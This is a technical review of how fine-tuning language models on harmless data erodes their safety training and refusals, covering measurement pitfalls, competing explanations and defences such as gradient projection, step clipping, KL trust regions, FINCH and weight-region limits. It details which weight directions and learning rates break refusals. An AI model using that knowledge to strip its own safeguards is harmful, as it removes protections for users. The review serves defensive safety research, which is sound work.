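Safety training teaches a language model to refuse dangerous requests, answer honestly and follow its developer's instructions. Few ordinary test questions depend on these habits, so a model can lose them while its average accuracy stays the same. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on four harmless datasets in turn, covering general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The released model gave harmful replies to 2.1% of 520 harmful requests. The fine-tuned model gave them to 36.7%, averaged over the four stages, and a second version, trained on more carefully chosen examples, gave them to 10.2%. The two fine-tuned versions scored within 1.6 points of each other on four general tests of reasoning and comprehension,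 so an operator could not have told from those tests which version gave more harmful replies.

An average over safety tests can mislead too. Suppose an update raises the probability of refusal from 90% to 95% on 970 of 1,000 harmful requests and lowers it to 10% on the other 30. The average rises to about 92%, but the model will now usually answer 30 harmful requests that it usually refused before. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) therefore argues for limiting how often safety gets worse, instead of limiting the average safety loss.

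### Safety loss after harmless fine-tuning

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, varied the learning rate while fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 harmless instructions and answers. Before they tuned the training settings, the model gave unsafe replies to 15.96% of harmful requests. Adjusting the learning rate, batch size and length of training cut this to 4.62%, with similar scores on an instruction-following test. At 0.00005, the highest of three rates, the model became less safe early in training and remained so through later passes over the data. With a lower rate and longer training, unsafe replies fell from 15.56% to 8.56%.

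The choice of data also mattered. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, another popular set of harmless instructions, produced unsafe replies to 18.46% of the requests. Fine-tuning it on 15,000 examples from a third set, ORCA, produced no unsafe replies.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, tested a much wider range of learning rates, from 0.0000001 to 0.001, with five passes over the data at each rate. As the rate rose, the share of harmful replies after ordinary fine-tuning rose from 53% to 80%. This supports Kim and colleagues' conclusion that higher rates do more damage, but not their conclusion that a well-chosen rate avoids most of it. The two studies used different harmful requests and scoring methods. The 53% at the lowest rate suggests either that many tiny steps add up or that the model already did badly on these requests before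 fine-tuning.

Other studies kept the rate fixed. Bach and colleagues used a rate of 0.0001 for the four-stage test, in which they trained only LoRA matrices. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared models and datasets instead of rates. An AI judge scored replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (safest) to 5 (most harmful).

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3 1.7B, all weights | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, all weights |
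|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 random maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |

Of these three datasets, the maths problems did the most damage to Qwen and the least to Llama. Training only LoRA matrices protected Llama almost completely but did little for Qwen. Even the ranking of risks found in one model may therefore not hold for another.

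Some updates seem to do no harm. Khattar, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, let models learn from unlabelled maths problems by sampling several answers and rewarding those that matched the majority. Over 250 steps, the share of harmful replies from Qwen2.5 1.5B stayed between 21% and 25%, against 22% at the start. Llama 3 8B showed no upward trend either. Khattar and colleagues did not compare learning rates, so a higher one might have given a different result. *Test-Time Training Undermines Existing Safety Guardrails* reports that weight updates during use have weakened refusals in other settings.

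### When broken text counts as harmful

A learning rate high enough to weaken refusals may also make a model repeat words or write gibberish, which some scoring methods count as harmful. Kim and colleagues used an AI judge and a keyword method, which treats a reply as safe only if it contains a phrase from a list of refusals. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 40, gives dangerous help with 10 and answers the other 50 with gibberish. The keyword method would count 60% of the replies as harmful, although only 10% could help anyone do harm.

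Gibberish becomes more common as the learning rate rises, so scoring it as harmful makes the curve of harm against learning rate too steep. A gradual loss of refusals can then look like a sudden collapse, when only the model's ability to write has changed suddenly. A classifier for dangerous content may make the opposite error and score gibberish as safe. It is unclear how much these errors affect published results.

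Keyword-based harm scores can also miss a real drop in refusals. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), models refused far less often after training on harmful data, but a keyword-based score fell for two of the defences tested and stayed the same for a third. The study instead relies on refusal rates and a score from a content-moderation model.

An operator can avoid most of this confusion by sorting replies into refusals, harmful answers, harmless answers and unusable text. The same test should include ordinary requests. If the model also answers those with gibberish, the learning rate has damaged its general ability and the safety result is hard to interpret.

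Each request also needs several replies, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes testing the same fine-tuned models five times after each pass over the training data. For a Mistral model trained on Dolly, the replies became more toxic on average, and their toxicity varied more. Some replies were highly toxic even when the average was fairly low. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a request 10% of the time, one try misses the problem 90% of the time, and 20 tries miss it 12% of the time.

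### Three explanations and their forecasts

Researchers have proposed several reasons why harmless data weakens safety training. Three of them imply different effects of raising the learning rate.

Safe models can become unsafe suddenly as their weights change. ShengYun Peng and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of several models in random directions and measured safety at each distance. As Bach and colleagues describe the results, small changes did not reduce safety, but beyond a certain distance the models changed abruptly from safe to unsafe. Their ability on ordinary tasks declined gradually.

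If this is right, raising the learning rate has no visible effect on safety until the model reaches the edge, so a good test result shortly before then can't be used to predict the loss of safety behaviour. Suppose the edge is 1 unit away and each update moves the weights by 0.01 units. The model reaches the edge after 100 updates in the same direction, or after about 10,000 in unrelated directions. At ten times the learning rate, those numbers fall to 10 and about 100.

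The edge may also be closer in some directions than in others. *AsFT* uses the difference in weights between an aligned model and an unaligned one as a reference direction. Moving the weights along this direction preserved safety, while moving them at right angles to it tended to damage safety quickly. This is hard to reconcile with the wide flat area in the earlier work, because in a model with billions of weights almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the reference. At the least, it suggests that displacement alone is a poor predictor of safety.

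A smooth decline can look like an edge. Springer and colleagues analyse fine-tuning that at first moves at right angles to the few directions that matter most for safety. The curvature of the new task's loss then bends the path towards those directions. If t is the learning rate times the number of updates, the distance moved in the sensitive directions grows with t². The safety loss grows with the square of that distance, so early in training it is at least about

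γ²t⁴/8

where γ measures how strongly the path bends towards the sensitive directions, with more weight on the most sensitive ones. If this loss is 0.1 after 100 updates, it is 1.6 after 200, 8.1 after 300 and 25.6 after 400. Doubling the rate brings the loss of 1.6 forward to update 100.

Springer and colleagues' experiments support the assumption that safety depends on a few sensitive directions, but they do not test the fourth-power law. The law also implies that halving the rate and doubling the number of updates leaves the loss of safety unchanged. Kim and colleagues got better results with a lower rate and longer training, which suggests otherwise, but they used noisy gradients, while the theory assumes a smooth path.

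The second explanation is that models tend to revert to their pretrained behaviour, which Jiaming Ji and colleagues (2024) call elasticity. In their theory, each dataset influences the model in proportion to its size, and the pretraining text is much larger than the set of safety examples. Further training on almost anything can therefore make the model revert. In their experiments, models trained on more good examples deteriorated faster when later trained on bad ones. Larger models declined faster at first and more slowly afterwards.

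Elasticity predicts a gradual decline that is steepest at the start. There is no sudden drop, but even the first few updates remove some safety training. Suppose each update undoes 1% of whatever safety training remains. After 50 updates, the model has lost 39% of the original amount. If doubling the learning rate doubles the share undone by each update, the model loses 64% over the same 50 updates.

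The third explanation, from Bach and colleagues, is that a minority of examples with large gradients cause most of the loss of safety behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on different selections of 3,000 examples from Dolly, using a learning rate of 0.00002. Harmful replies rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the examples that had the largest gradients, to 12.7% with a random selection and to 5.8% with examples near the median. Most of the high-gradient examples called for very short answers, which conflicted with the model's tendency to produce long ones. Their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the examples near the median. Training on the high-gradient examples also moved the model's output probabilities closer to those of the pretrained model, as elasticity predicts.

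If a few examples cause most of the loss of safety, it should happen in bursts when those examples arrive. Their gradients were on average 4.3 times as large as those of moderate examples, so under plain gradient descent each would move the weights about 4.3 times as far. A learning rate that is safe for typical inputs could therefore be too high for unusual ones. Raising the rate would make each burst larger.

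*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) provides evidence against this account. In one test, a model that had refused every harmful request complied with 83% of them after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Choosing the examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety lowered the figure only to 54.2%. This shows that apparently mild examples can cause severe damage, although it does not directly contradict Bach and colleagues, because the selection used the direction of the gradients and not their size.

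All three explanations may be partly right. Unusual examples could push a model back towards its pretrained behaviour until it crosses an edge. Testing refusals every few updates during the pilot sweep can show which pattern a system follows. Large early losses that taper off suggest reversion, while a long stable period followed by a jump suggests an edge. If the loss grows about sixteenfold each time the number of updates doubles, the curved-path theory fits better. Jumps that follow particular inputs suggest that those examples are the cause.

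Until the pilot settles the question, an operator should plan for safety behaviour to fail abruptly above some learning rate. If the model still refuses harmful requests at a learning rate of 0.00001 but not at 0.0001, the pilot gives no basis for choosing a rate in between. The sample also has to be large enough, since a model that passes 300 independent tests without a harmful answer could still fail about 1% of the time, at 95% confidence. The inputs used to measure KL divergence should include safety-related ones.

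Springer and colleagues propose a further check that needs no harmful requests. They use gradients on 100 safe replies to estimate which weight directions matter for safety, then calculate how much an update moves the model along them. When they trained all the weights, this score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones. It did not work reliably with LoRA, which many adapting systems use.

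### Constraining updates to protect safety

One defence removes the part of each gradient that points in a safety-relevant direction:

g′ = g − U(Uᵀg)

Here g is the gradient for the new task, and the columns of U are safety-relevant directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. If g is (3, 1) and the only protected direction is (0, 1), the system uses (3, 0) instead. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use the same formula for the opposite purpose, to stop safety training from damaging general abilities. They stress that it gives only a local, first-order guarantee. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that a single example is enough to locate the safety direction at each step, which could make frequent recalculation practical.

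The operator should recalculate the sensitive directions often because they can rotate as the weights change. If a protected direction has rotated by 5 degrees since the last calculation, an update of length 1 that avoids the old direction can still move the weights up to 0.087 units along the new one. A higher learning rate produces more rotation between calculations, so the operator has to recalculate more often. Springer and colleagues argue that a projection fixed at the start will eventually fail because of this rotation.

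Peng and colleagues constrain both a model's weights and its activations, the numbers that pass between layers. Their method, CWAC, projects weight updates onto directions that barely affect the model's outputs on harmful prompts, and penalises changes in about 100 internal features associated with refusal. They argue that limiting the weight changes in one layer is not enough, because changes elsewhere can alter that layer's input.

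With a learning rate of 0.00002 and 5,000 harmless examples per task, CWAC cut the average share of harmful replies from 52.45% to 10.81% on Llama 2 7B and from 64.45% to 24.22% on Mistral 7B. Average task accuracy on Llama was 85.12%, compared with 85.04% under ordinary fine-tuning. Using both constraints was usually better than using one, but in a separate comparison on Mistral, the weight constraint alone produced fewer harmful replies (19.25%) than both together (23.82%).

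CWAC needs about 6.5 hours on one GPU to learn the internal features and 18 minutes to calculate the weight directions, and then adds less than 10% to training time. The features and directions are specific to one released model, and Peng and colleagues have not shown how long they stay valid while a model keeps changing. CWAC also does not make high learning rates safe. In the test of different rates, the share of harmful replies with CWAC still rose from 35% to 68%.

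Bach and colleagues' defence selects which examples the model trains on, without changing the update rule. It discards examples with unusually high or low loss, then trains on the 20% of each batch whose gradient sizes are closest to the median. In the four-stage test, this cut harmful replies from 36.7% to 10.2% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 44.2% to 18.3% on Llama 3.1 8B. Choosing the same share of examples at random reduced them only to 31.1% and 31.9%, so training on less data explains only part of the improvement. Performance on the new tasks was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning, or better, but training took 1.5 times as long.

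Limiting gradient size without discarding any examples lowered the figure for Qwen only to 31.2%. Bach and colleagues conclude that the choice of examples matters more than gradient size. However, they used a version of Adam, which rescales gradients anyway, so the limit may not have shortened the steps much.

Selection has two drawbacks for a model that learns in use. A system that adapts to one prompt at a time has no batch to select from. The filter also tends to remove examples with very short answers, even though a customer may want the model to learn to answer that way.

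In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) vary the strength of the constraint during training. They estimate the safety risk continuously, using either an AI judge or the model's activations before it replies, and restrict updates more tightly when the risk rises. They report that this preserved safety in models with 3 to 8 billion weights while keeping task performance competitive. The protection depends on the risk estimate, so if the judge rates gibberish as safe, the constraint could loosen just as the model is breaking down.

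## Capping each update and the total distance moved

An operator can limit how far the model moves in any direction, whatever the data contain. The limit can apply to the weights or the outputs, and to a single update or the total change since release. By contrast, filtering examples or removing sensitive directions protects safety only if the operator can identify those examples or directions.

### How far a schedule lets the weights move

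With plain gradient steps, update t moves the weights by a distance ηₜ‖gₜ‖, where gₜ is the gradient. If no gradient is longer than G, the displacement after T updates is at most

‖θ_T − θ₀‖ ≤ G · (η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T)

because the straight line between two points is never longer than the path between them. With momentum, the effective rate η/(1 − β) replaces η.

The table compares three schedules that start at a rate of 0.01, with G = 1.

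| Schedule | Rate at update 1,000 | Largest displacement after 10,000 updates | Largest displacement after 1,000,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 divided by the update number | 0.00001 | 0.098 | 0.144 |
| Multiplied by 0.99 after each update | 0.00000044 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Multiplying the rate by 0.99 after each update permanently limits the total distance, because the rates add up to at most 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. Dividing the initial rate by the update number gives no permanent limit, but the total grows so slowly that it would not reach 1 in any realistic deployment. Both schedules limit the distance by ending most of the learning early, so neither suits a model that has to track a target that keeps changing. Restarting the 0.99 schedule every week to keep the model learning allows up to one more unit of displacement each time, or up to 52 in a year.

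The constant rate moves the weights by 100 only if all 10,000 gradients point the same way. If the gradients have length 1 but independent directions that average to zero, the typical displacement is η√T, or about 1. Real data usually fall between these cases, and even a weak common direction eventually moves the weights further than the noise does. Suppose each gradient of length 1 has a constant component of 0.1 and the rest is independent noise. The noise moves the weights further at first, but the constant component catches up after about 100 updates. After 10,000 updates, the constant component has moved the weights by 10 and the noise by about 1.

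The bound is most useful for planning. Once the system is running, the operator can keep a copy of the released weights and measure the displacement directly. The measurement should use the stored weights, because rounding can cancel small updates. Shenfeld and colleagues found this when training in bfloat16, a compact number format. Numbers just above 1 in that format are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. A very low learning rate can therefore keep some weights from changing.

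### Clipping gradients and clipping steps

The displacement bound needs a known G, but real gradients can be arbitrarily long. Gradient clipping enforces a maximum by shortening any gradient that exceeds a threshold:

g ← g · min(1, G/‖g‖)

Clipping with a threshold of 1 shortens the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, to (0.6, 0.8). *Generalization error bounds for iterative learning algorithms with bounded updates* (2023) notes that under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, clipping at a threshold G keeps each step no longer than ηG. Clipping does not limit the total distance moved, since many short steps in one direction can still take the model far from where it started.

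Under Adam, clipping the gradient does not cap the step in this way. Adam moves each weight by

η · m/(√v + c)

where m and v are the running averages of the weight's gradient and squared gradient, and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If clipping shrinks every gradient to a hundredth of its size, m and √v both shrink to a hundredth, and the step hardly changes. *Differentially Private Generation of Small Images* (2020) shows that once the threshold is below every gradient's length, training no longer depends on the threshold. Clipping only some of the gradients does change the path, because it reduces the influence of unusually large ones, as *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) explains.

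Experiments on language models fit this account. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* reports tests of tighter clipping on two models that learned new facts with AdamW, a common version of Adam. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.01 only reduced the average drop in older abilities from 9.6 to 8.3 points on Qwen3 4B and from 9.0 to 8.5 on Llama 3 8B. At a threshold of 0.0001, the drops were 4.6 points on Qwen and 0.4 on Llama, but accuracy on the new facts fell from about 83% to 58.5% and 62.8%, respectively.

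The constant c may explain why very tight clipping had an effect. A gradient of length 0.0001 spread evenly over 4 billion weights gives each weight a gradient of about 0.0000000016. The usual value of c is 0.00000001, about six times larger, so c makes up most of the divisor and shortens the step. Extreme clipping then works like a lower learning rate, and the model learns less, as it would at that lower rate.

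Adam does have a limit of its own, which depends on η. The paper that introduced the method, *Adam* (2014), gives a limit of approximately η per weight and a higher one, about 3.2η at the usual settings, for a sudden large gradient after a long run of zeros. That is not the true worst case. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026) derives a bound based on the constant

(1 − β₁)/√((1 − β₂)(1 − β₁²/β₂))

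which is about 7.3 when β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. A weight approaches a step of 7.3η when its gradients keep the same sign and grow by about 11% per update, as they might when training starts to diverge.

These limits apply to each weight separately, so the whole step can be much longer than the change in any one weight. If each of a billion weights moves by 0.00001, the step has length 0.32. A plain gradient step at the same learning rate, with gradients clipped to length 1, could be no longer than 0.00001.

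Adam also causes a problem in short deployments. On its first step, m equals the gradient and √v equals the gradient's size, so almost every weight moves by the full η, however small its gradient. A system that restarts Adam for each prompt takes such a step every time. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) reports a related problem in CLIP models trained on a few examples, where Adam's step can be in a good direction but too large. Correcting the overall size of the first step removed most of the models' collapse.

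The more reliable approach is to clip the step itself, after Adam has rescaled the gradient. *Adafactor* (2018) uses the rule

Û = U/max(1, RMS(U)/d)

Here U is the proposed step before multiplication by the learning rate η, RMS(U) is its root-mean-square size per weight, and d is the threshold. In a model with n weights, the final step has length at most ηd√n.

A threshold can also adjust during training. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) shortens any Adam step longer than twice the median length of recent steps. When its image models trained normally, the 99th percentile of step length was 1.3 to 1.5 times the median, but during a collapse steps reached 12 to 20 times the median. The rule prevented collapse on two datasets whose best gradient-clipping thresholds differed tenfold.

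A limit set relative to recent steps catches sudden jumps but can miss gradual growth. If steps grow by 1% per update and the median covers the last 100 updates, each step is only about 1.6 times the median, which is too small to trigger the limit. Yet after 500 updates, the steps are about 145 times their original length. A deployed system therefore also needs a fixed maximum step length.

### Limiting the region the weights can reach

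To cap the total displacement, the operator can project the weights back into a ball of radius r around the released weights after each update:

θ ← θ₀ + (θ − θ₀) · min(1, r/‖θ − θ₀‖)

If the maximum distance from the released weights is r = 1 and an update changes the weights' offset from release to (0.9, 1.2), a distance of 1.5, projection reduces the offset to (0.6, 0.8). This is a hard limit for any optimiser and any number of updates, whereas an anchor only pulls the weights back towards their released values.

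Projection does not control the speed of change inside the ball. With steps of length 0.01, a model can move from the center of a ball of radius 1 to its edge in 100 updates. It can later move to the opposite edge, a distance of 2, without breaking the limit. Once the model is at the edge, projection undoes any learning that requires moving further out. If this happens often, it is a reason to review the model before enlarging the ball.

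The operator can also restrict which changes are possible by freezing most of the weights, or by using LoRA to limit each change to a low-rank matrix, the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a rank of 8 reduces the number of trainable values from 16.8 million to 65,536. A low rank doesn't limit the size of the change, because doubling the values in one of the two matrices doubles the change to the layer. The operator still has to limit the size of the product.

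Low-rank updates (LoRA) can still cause severe forgetting. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* reports that teaching Qwen3 4B to follow instructions in Galician lowered its scores on older abilities by an average of 13.4 points with LoRA and 14.3 points with all weights trainable. The LoRA version lost 45.6 points on a test of instruction following. When the training task was chemistry questions, the average drop was only 2.1 points with LoRA, compared with 10.9 with all weights trainable, but LoRA also learned less, reaching 51.7% accuracy compared with 62.5%.

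### Limiting the change in outputs

An operator can use a limit on how far the weights move to limit changes in behaviour only if they know how strongly the outputs depend on the weights. Suppose a model answers yes or no, and its log-odds of answering yes are 100a + 0.01b, where a and b are weights that start at zero. Raising a by 0.05 changes the probability of yes from 50% to 99.3%, while the same increase in b changes it by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

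For small changes, KL divergence measures this sensitivity:

KL ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

Here Δθ is the change in the weights and F is the Fisher information matrix, defined as

F = E[∇log p(y | x) · ∇log p(y | x)ᵀ]

The average covers inputs x from a chosen set and outputs y that the model generates for them. To first order, ΔθᵀFΔθ is the average squared change in the log-probability of those outputs. A KL of 0.02 therefore means a typical change of 0.2 in log-probability, or roughly 20% in probability.

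A plain gradient step has Δθ = −ηg, so its KL is about ½η²gᵀFg. Setting this equal to a budget ε gives the largest allowed learning rate:

η = √(2ε/(gᵀFg))

With ε = 0.02 and gᵀFg = 4, the largest allowed learning rate is 0.1. If the next gradient lies in a more sensitive direction and gᵀFg is 400, the largest allowed rate falls to 0.01. The operator sets the limit on the change in behaviour, and the learning rate varies with the data to stay within it.

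Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, used this approach in reinforcement learning, where a large update can ruin the behaviour that generates the next batch of data. They also changed the direction of the step from g to s = F⁻¹g, calculated approximately, which gives the most improvement for a given KL. They then used the same formula with s in place of g. Suppose there are two weights, F is a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1, and g = (1, 1). With a KL budget of 0.02, the plain gradient step improves the objective by about 0.04, while the step along s = (0.01, 1) improves it by about 0.20. The step along s gains more because it mainly moves the weight that has little effect on the outputs.

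For a large model, F is too big to store, since it has an entry for every pair of weights. Software can calculate the product Fg without storing F, which takes about as much computation as one gradient. The plain-gradient rule needs one such product. Schulman and colleagues used ten to find the direction s, but calculated them on a tenth of the data to save time.

The approximation can badly underestimate the KL when the model starts out confident. Suppose the model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, and an update lowers the log-odds of refusal by 5. The formula predicts a KL of 0.12, but the probability of refusal falls to 40% and the actual KL is 0.86, about seven times the prediction. Confident outputs barely respond to small changes in the weights, so an estimate based on F understates the effect of a large change.

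For this reason, the operator should measure the real KL after each proposed step, as follows:

1. Save the current weights and apply the proposed step.
2. Run the released and updated models on a probe set, a fixed set of test inputs, and calculate the KL between their outputs. The released model's outputs can be stored in advance.
3. If the KL exceeds the budget, restore the saved weights and try half the step.
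4. If the step still fails after several halvings, reject it.

For a small step from the released weights, halving the step cuts the KL to about a quarter. Halving a step with a measured KL of 0.05 would reduce the KL to about 0.0125, which fits a budget of 0.02. Schulman and colleagues also shrank each step until it satisfied the KL limit and improved the objective. Without this check, their method occasionally took steps that caused a "catastrophic degradation of performance". The check may be unnecessary in simpler problems. For example, *Signal-Adaptive Trust Regions for Gradient-Free Optimization of Recurrent Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) uses the approximation to calculate a step directly. However, it limits the change in a distribution over candidate weights rather than in a network's outputs.

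Capping the total distance moved requires comparing each updated model with the released model. Schulman and colleagues compared each model with the one just before it, which limits the speed of change but not the total change. Ten steps in the same direction, each with a KL of 0.02 from the previous model, can produce a KL of about 2 from the released model, because KL grows with the square of the distance. If the directions are unrelated, the KL from the released model is about 0.2. An operator who wants to control both the speed of change and the total change needs a separate limit for each.

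It also matters whether a KL budget is set per token or per reply, because a budget that looks strict per token can permit completely different replies. For a single output, a KL of 0.02 means that the probability of any event, such as refusal, can change by at most 10 percentage points. Over a reply of 100 tokens, an average KL of 0.02 per token adds up to 2, and the same inequality no longer limits how much that probability can change.

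An average can also hide large changes. An average KL of 0.02 over 1,000 inputs could mean a KL of 2 on ten of them and no change on the rest. Schulman and colleagues first derived a limit that applied to every situation the system could encounter, but they replaced it with a limit on the average because the original created too many constraints to solve. An operator who checks a finite probe set can also limit the largest KL on any one input.

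Some training targets use less of the KL budget than others. In the odd-or-even digit test by Shenfeld and colleagues, the model could label an even digit with any even number and still be right. They calculated which fully correct labels required the smallest KL from the original model. Training on these labels caused less forgetting than training on arbitrary correct labels or using reinforcement learning. When several answers to a user's question are acceptable, an operator should therefore prefer to train on one the model was already likely to give.

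### Lower learning rates when the loss is high

Calculating gᵀFg for every update may take too much computation in a live system. A simpler option is to set the rate from the training loss, which the system already calculates. Xu and colleagues' learned rates also vary with the input, but their network sets them to improve the answer and does not limit forgetting.

*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* turns its bound on the forgetting from each step into a rule called FINCH. In full, the bound is

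increase in old loss ≤ C₁η√L + C₂η²L

L is the loss on the current batch, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network. The gradient depends on the gap between the model's predicted probabilities and the target, and the size of this gap is at most √(2L). A batch with a low loss therefore cannot have a very large gradient. A smaller gradient gives a smaller step, which limits how much the probability of any old answer can change.

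To hold the main term C₁η√L constant, FINCH sets

η = the smaller of η_base/√(L̄ + c) and η_max

Here the operator tunes η_base, c is a tiny constant, and η_max is 0.00005 in all the experiments. L̄ is a moving average of the loss, made up of 90% of its previous value and 10% of the current batch's loss. If η_base is 0.00001, the rate is 0.000005 when the average loss is 4, 0.00001 when it is 1, and 0.00002 when it is 0.25. The rate reaches η_max when the average loss falls to 0.04.

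The experiments trained Qwen3 4B and Llama 3 8B on facts about fictional authors, chemistry questions and instructions in Galician. Each cell in the table gives the score on the new task, followed by the average change in points on four tests of older abilities. The Galician score is how often a judge preferred the new model to the original, adjusted for ties. The low constant rate is the highest one that kept average forgetting below two points on validation tests.

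| Task and model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Low constant rate | FINCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts, Qwen3 4B | 83.5% / −9.6 | 65.8% / −1.5 | 83.3% / +0.1 |
| New facts, Llama 3 8B | 83.3% / −9.0 | 69.5% / −1.4 | 84.3% / −1.2 |
| Chemistry, Qwen3 4B | 62.5% / −10.9 | 56.7% / +0.6 | 65.0% / −1.6 |
| Chemistry, Llama 3 8B | 55.8% / −9.6 | 51.7% / −0.1 | 56.7% / +1.7 |
| Galician, Qwen3 4B | 89.0% / −14.3 | 77.5% / −0.7 | 90.0% / −2.4 |
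| Galician, Llama 3 8B | 97.0% / −8.5 | 94.0% / −1.8 | 98.5% / −0.5 |

Across the six rows, older abilities dropped by a total of 61.9 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 3.9 with FINCH, a reduction of about 93%. The low constant rate did almost as well, at 4.9 points, but scored lower on every new task. FINCH's main advantage over a low rate is therefore that the model learns new tasks better. FINCH uses a low learning rate at the start, when the loss is high, and raises it later.

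Some individual losses were larger than the averages. After learning Galician with FINCH, Qwen3 lost 5.1 points on a test of general knowledge. After learning the new facts with FINCH, it lost 2.6 points on a test of truthfulness, compared with 13.9 under ordinary fine-tuning. Its stated confidence also became less accurate, although by less than with ordinary fine-tuning. The experiments did not measure refusals of harmful requests.

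FINCH limits how fast the model forgets but not how much it forgets in total. If each update can raise the old loss by at most a fixed amount, the bound after T updates is T times that amount. The constants C₁ and C₂ are unknown in practice, so the operator cannot turn the bound into a number of points and has to choose η_base by experiment. The proof covers plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, in which a smaller gradient does not necessarily mean a smaller step.

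The moving average delays the response to a sudden shift. If the loss has been steady at 1 and jumps to 4, the average rises only to 1.3 on the first batch, and the learning rate falls by 12% instead of the 50% given by the theory. After ten batches, the rate has fallen by 42%. A system that makes three updates per prompt would finish before the rule had much effect. An operator could use the current batch's loss alone, but the learning rate would be noisier.

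FINCH could also be dangerous with a proxy loss such as entropy. Entropy approaches zero as a classifier collapses, so a rule that raises the learning rate as the loss falls would speed up the collapse. The theory behind FINCH assumes that the targets are correct, in which case a low loss means the model is predicting well.

### Small weight changes and untested inputs

The main objection to limiting weight changes is that a very small change can have a large effect on behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting sometimes occurred after small changes and sometimes did not occur after large ones. A limit tight enough to rule out every harmful change may also rule out most useful learning, while a looser limit may allow models that behave very differently.

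Limits on outputs avoid this problem for the inputs in the probe set, but give no direct information about other inputs. If one request in 10,000 concerns a certain poison, a random probe set of 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of containing none. The model could stop refusing requests about that poison while its measured KL stayed at zero. Deliberately adding rare and dangerous requests helps, but only with risks the operator has thought of. Limits on weights and outputs therefore work better together, because the limit on weight displacement still applies when the probe set misses a problem.

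Researchers have also tried to find a region of weights in which performance provably stays acceptable. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) assign each weight a minimum and maximum value. They calculate bounds on the network's outputs that hold for every combination of weights within those ranges, then search for wide ranges that still guarantee a chosen accuracy on the old task. After any later update, the system moves each weight that has left its range back to the nearest allowed value. The guarantee does not depend on the new data or the learning rate.

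The guarantee requires the test examples for the old task to be a random sample of that task. To certify an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence from 1,000 examples, the worst error calculated for those examples must be no more than 6.1%. With 10,000 examples, it can be up to 8.8%. Because the guarantee covers only average accuracy, the model can still fail on rare inputs.

The certified region can be too restrictive to be useful. In one test, a network learned some handwritten digits and then had to learn others while its weights stayed within the region. It reached only 20% accuracy on the second task, because the search had given the widest ranges to weights that made little difference. When Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used a small sample of the second task to choose which weights could move, accuracy rose to 73%. The output bounds also become looser in deeper and wider networks,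 which can leave the early layers almost frozen. In tests with language models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues froze the models and trained only a linear classifier on top.

It is also possible to check each live output instead of relying on a sample. Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez (2026), in *Reference-Tail Trust*, do this mainly for graph neural networks, which make predictions about linked items such as papers that cite each other. Their system keeps the released weights fixed and adapts the network's internal calculations for each request. It serves the adapted prediction only if it can prove that, for every possible class,

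adapted probability ≥ e^(−H) × released probability

Otherwise it serves the released model's prediction. With H = 0.1, no class can lose more than 9.5% of its original probability. The rule also limits increases, so a class that starts at 1% can rise to at most about 10.4%.

On a citation-network benchmark, the adapted predictions lowered the average loss per request by 0.0065. With 95% confidence, the loss rose by more than the tolerance of 0.002 on fewer than 1% of requests. The system took 1.42 times as long as the released model.

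A language-model operator could enforce the same kind of limit by running the released and updated models side by side and mixing their probabilities for each token. This would roughly double the computing for each reply, and the protection would weaken for longer replies. With H = 0.1 per token, a particular 100-token reply is guaranteed to keep only e^(−10), or about 0.005%, of its original probability, so a refusal of that length could still become very unlikely.

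## Pulling the model back: anchors, averaged weights, replay and resets

Projection keeps the weights within a fixed distance of the released model but does not prevent harmful changes within that distance. A system that keeps its updates can therefore accumulate errors for months without reaching the limit. Other controls counter accumulated change by pulling the weights back, replaying old data or restoring the released model.

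### Anchor penalties

An anchor penalty adds a term to the loss that grows with displacement:

L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

The gradient of the extra term is λ(θ − θ₀), so if gₜ is the gradient on the new data, each update becomes

θₜ₊₁ − θ₀ = (1 − ηλ)(θₜ − θ₀) − ηgₜ

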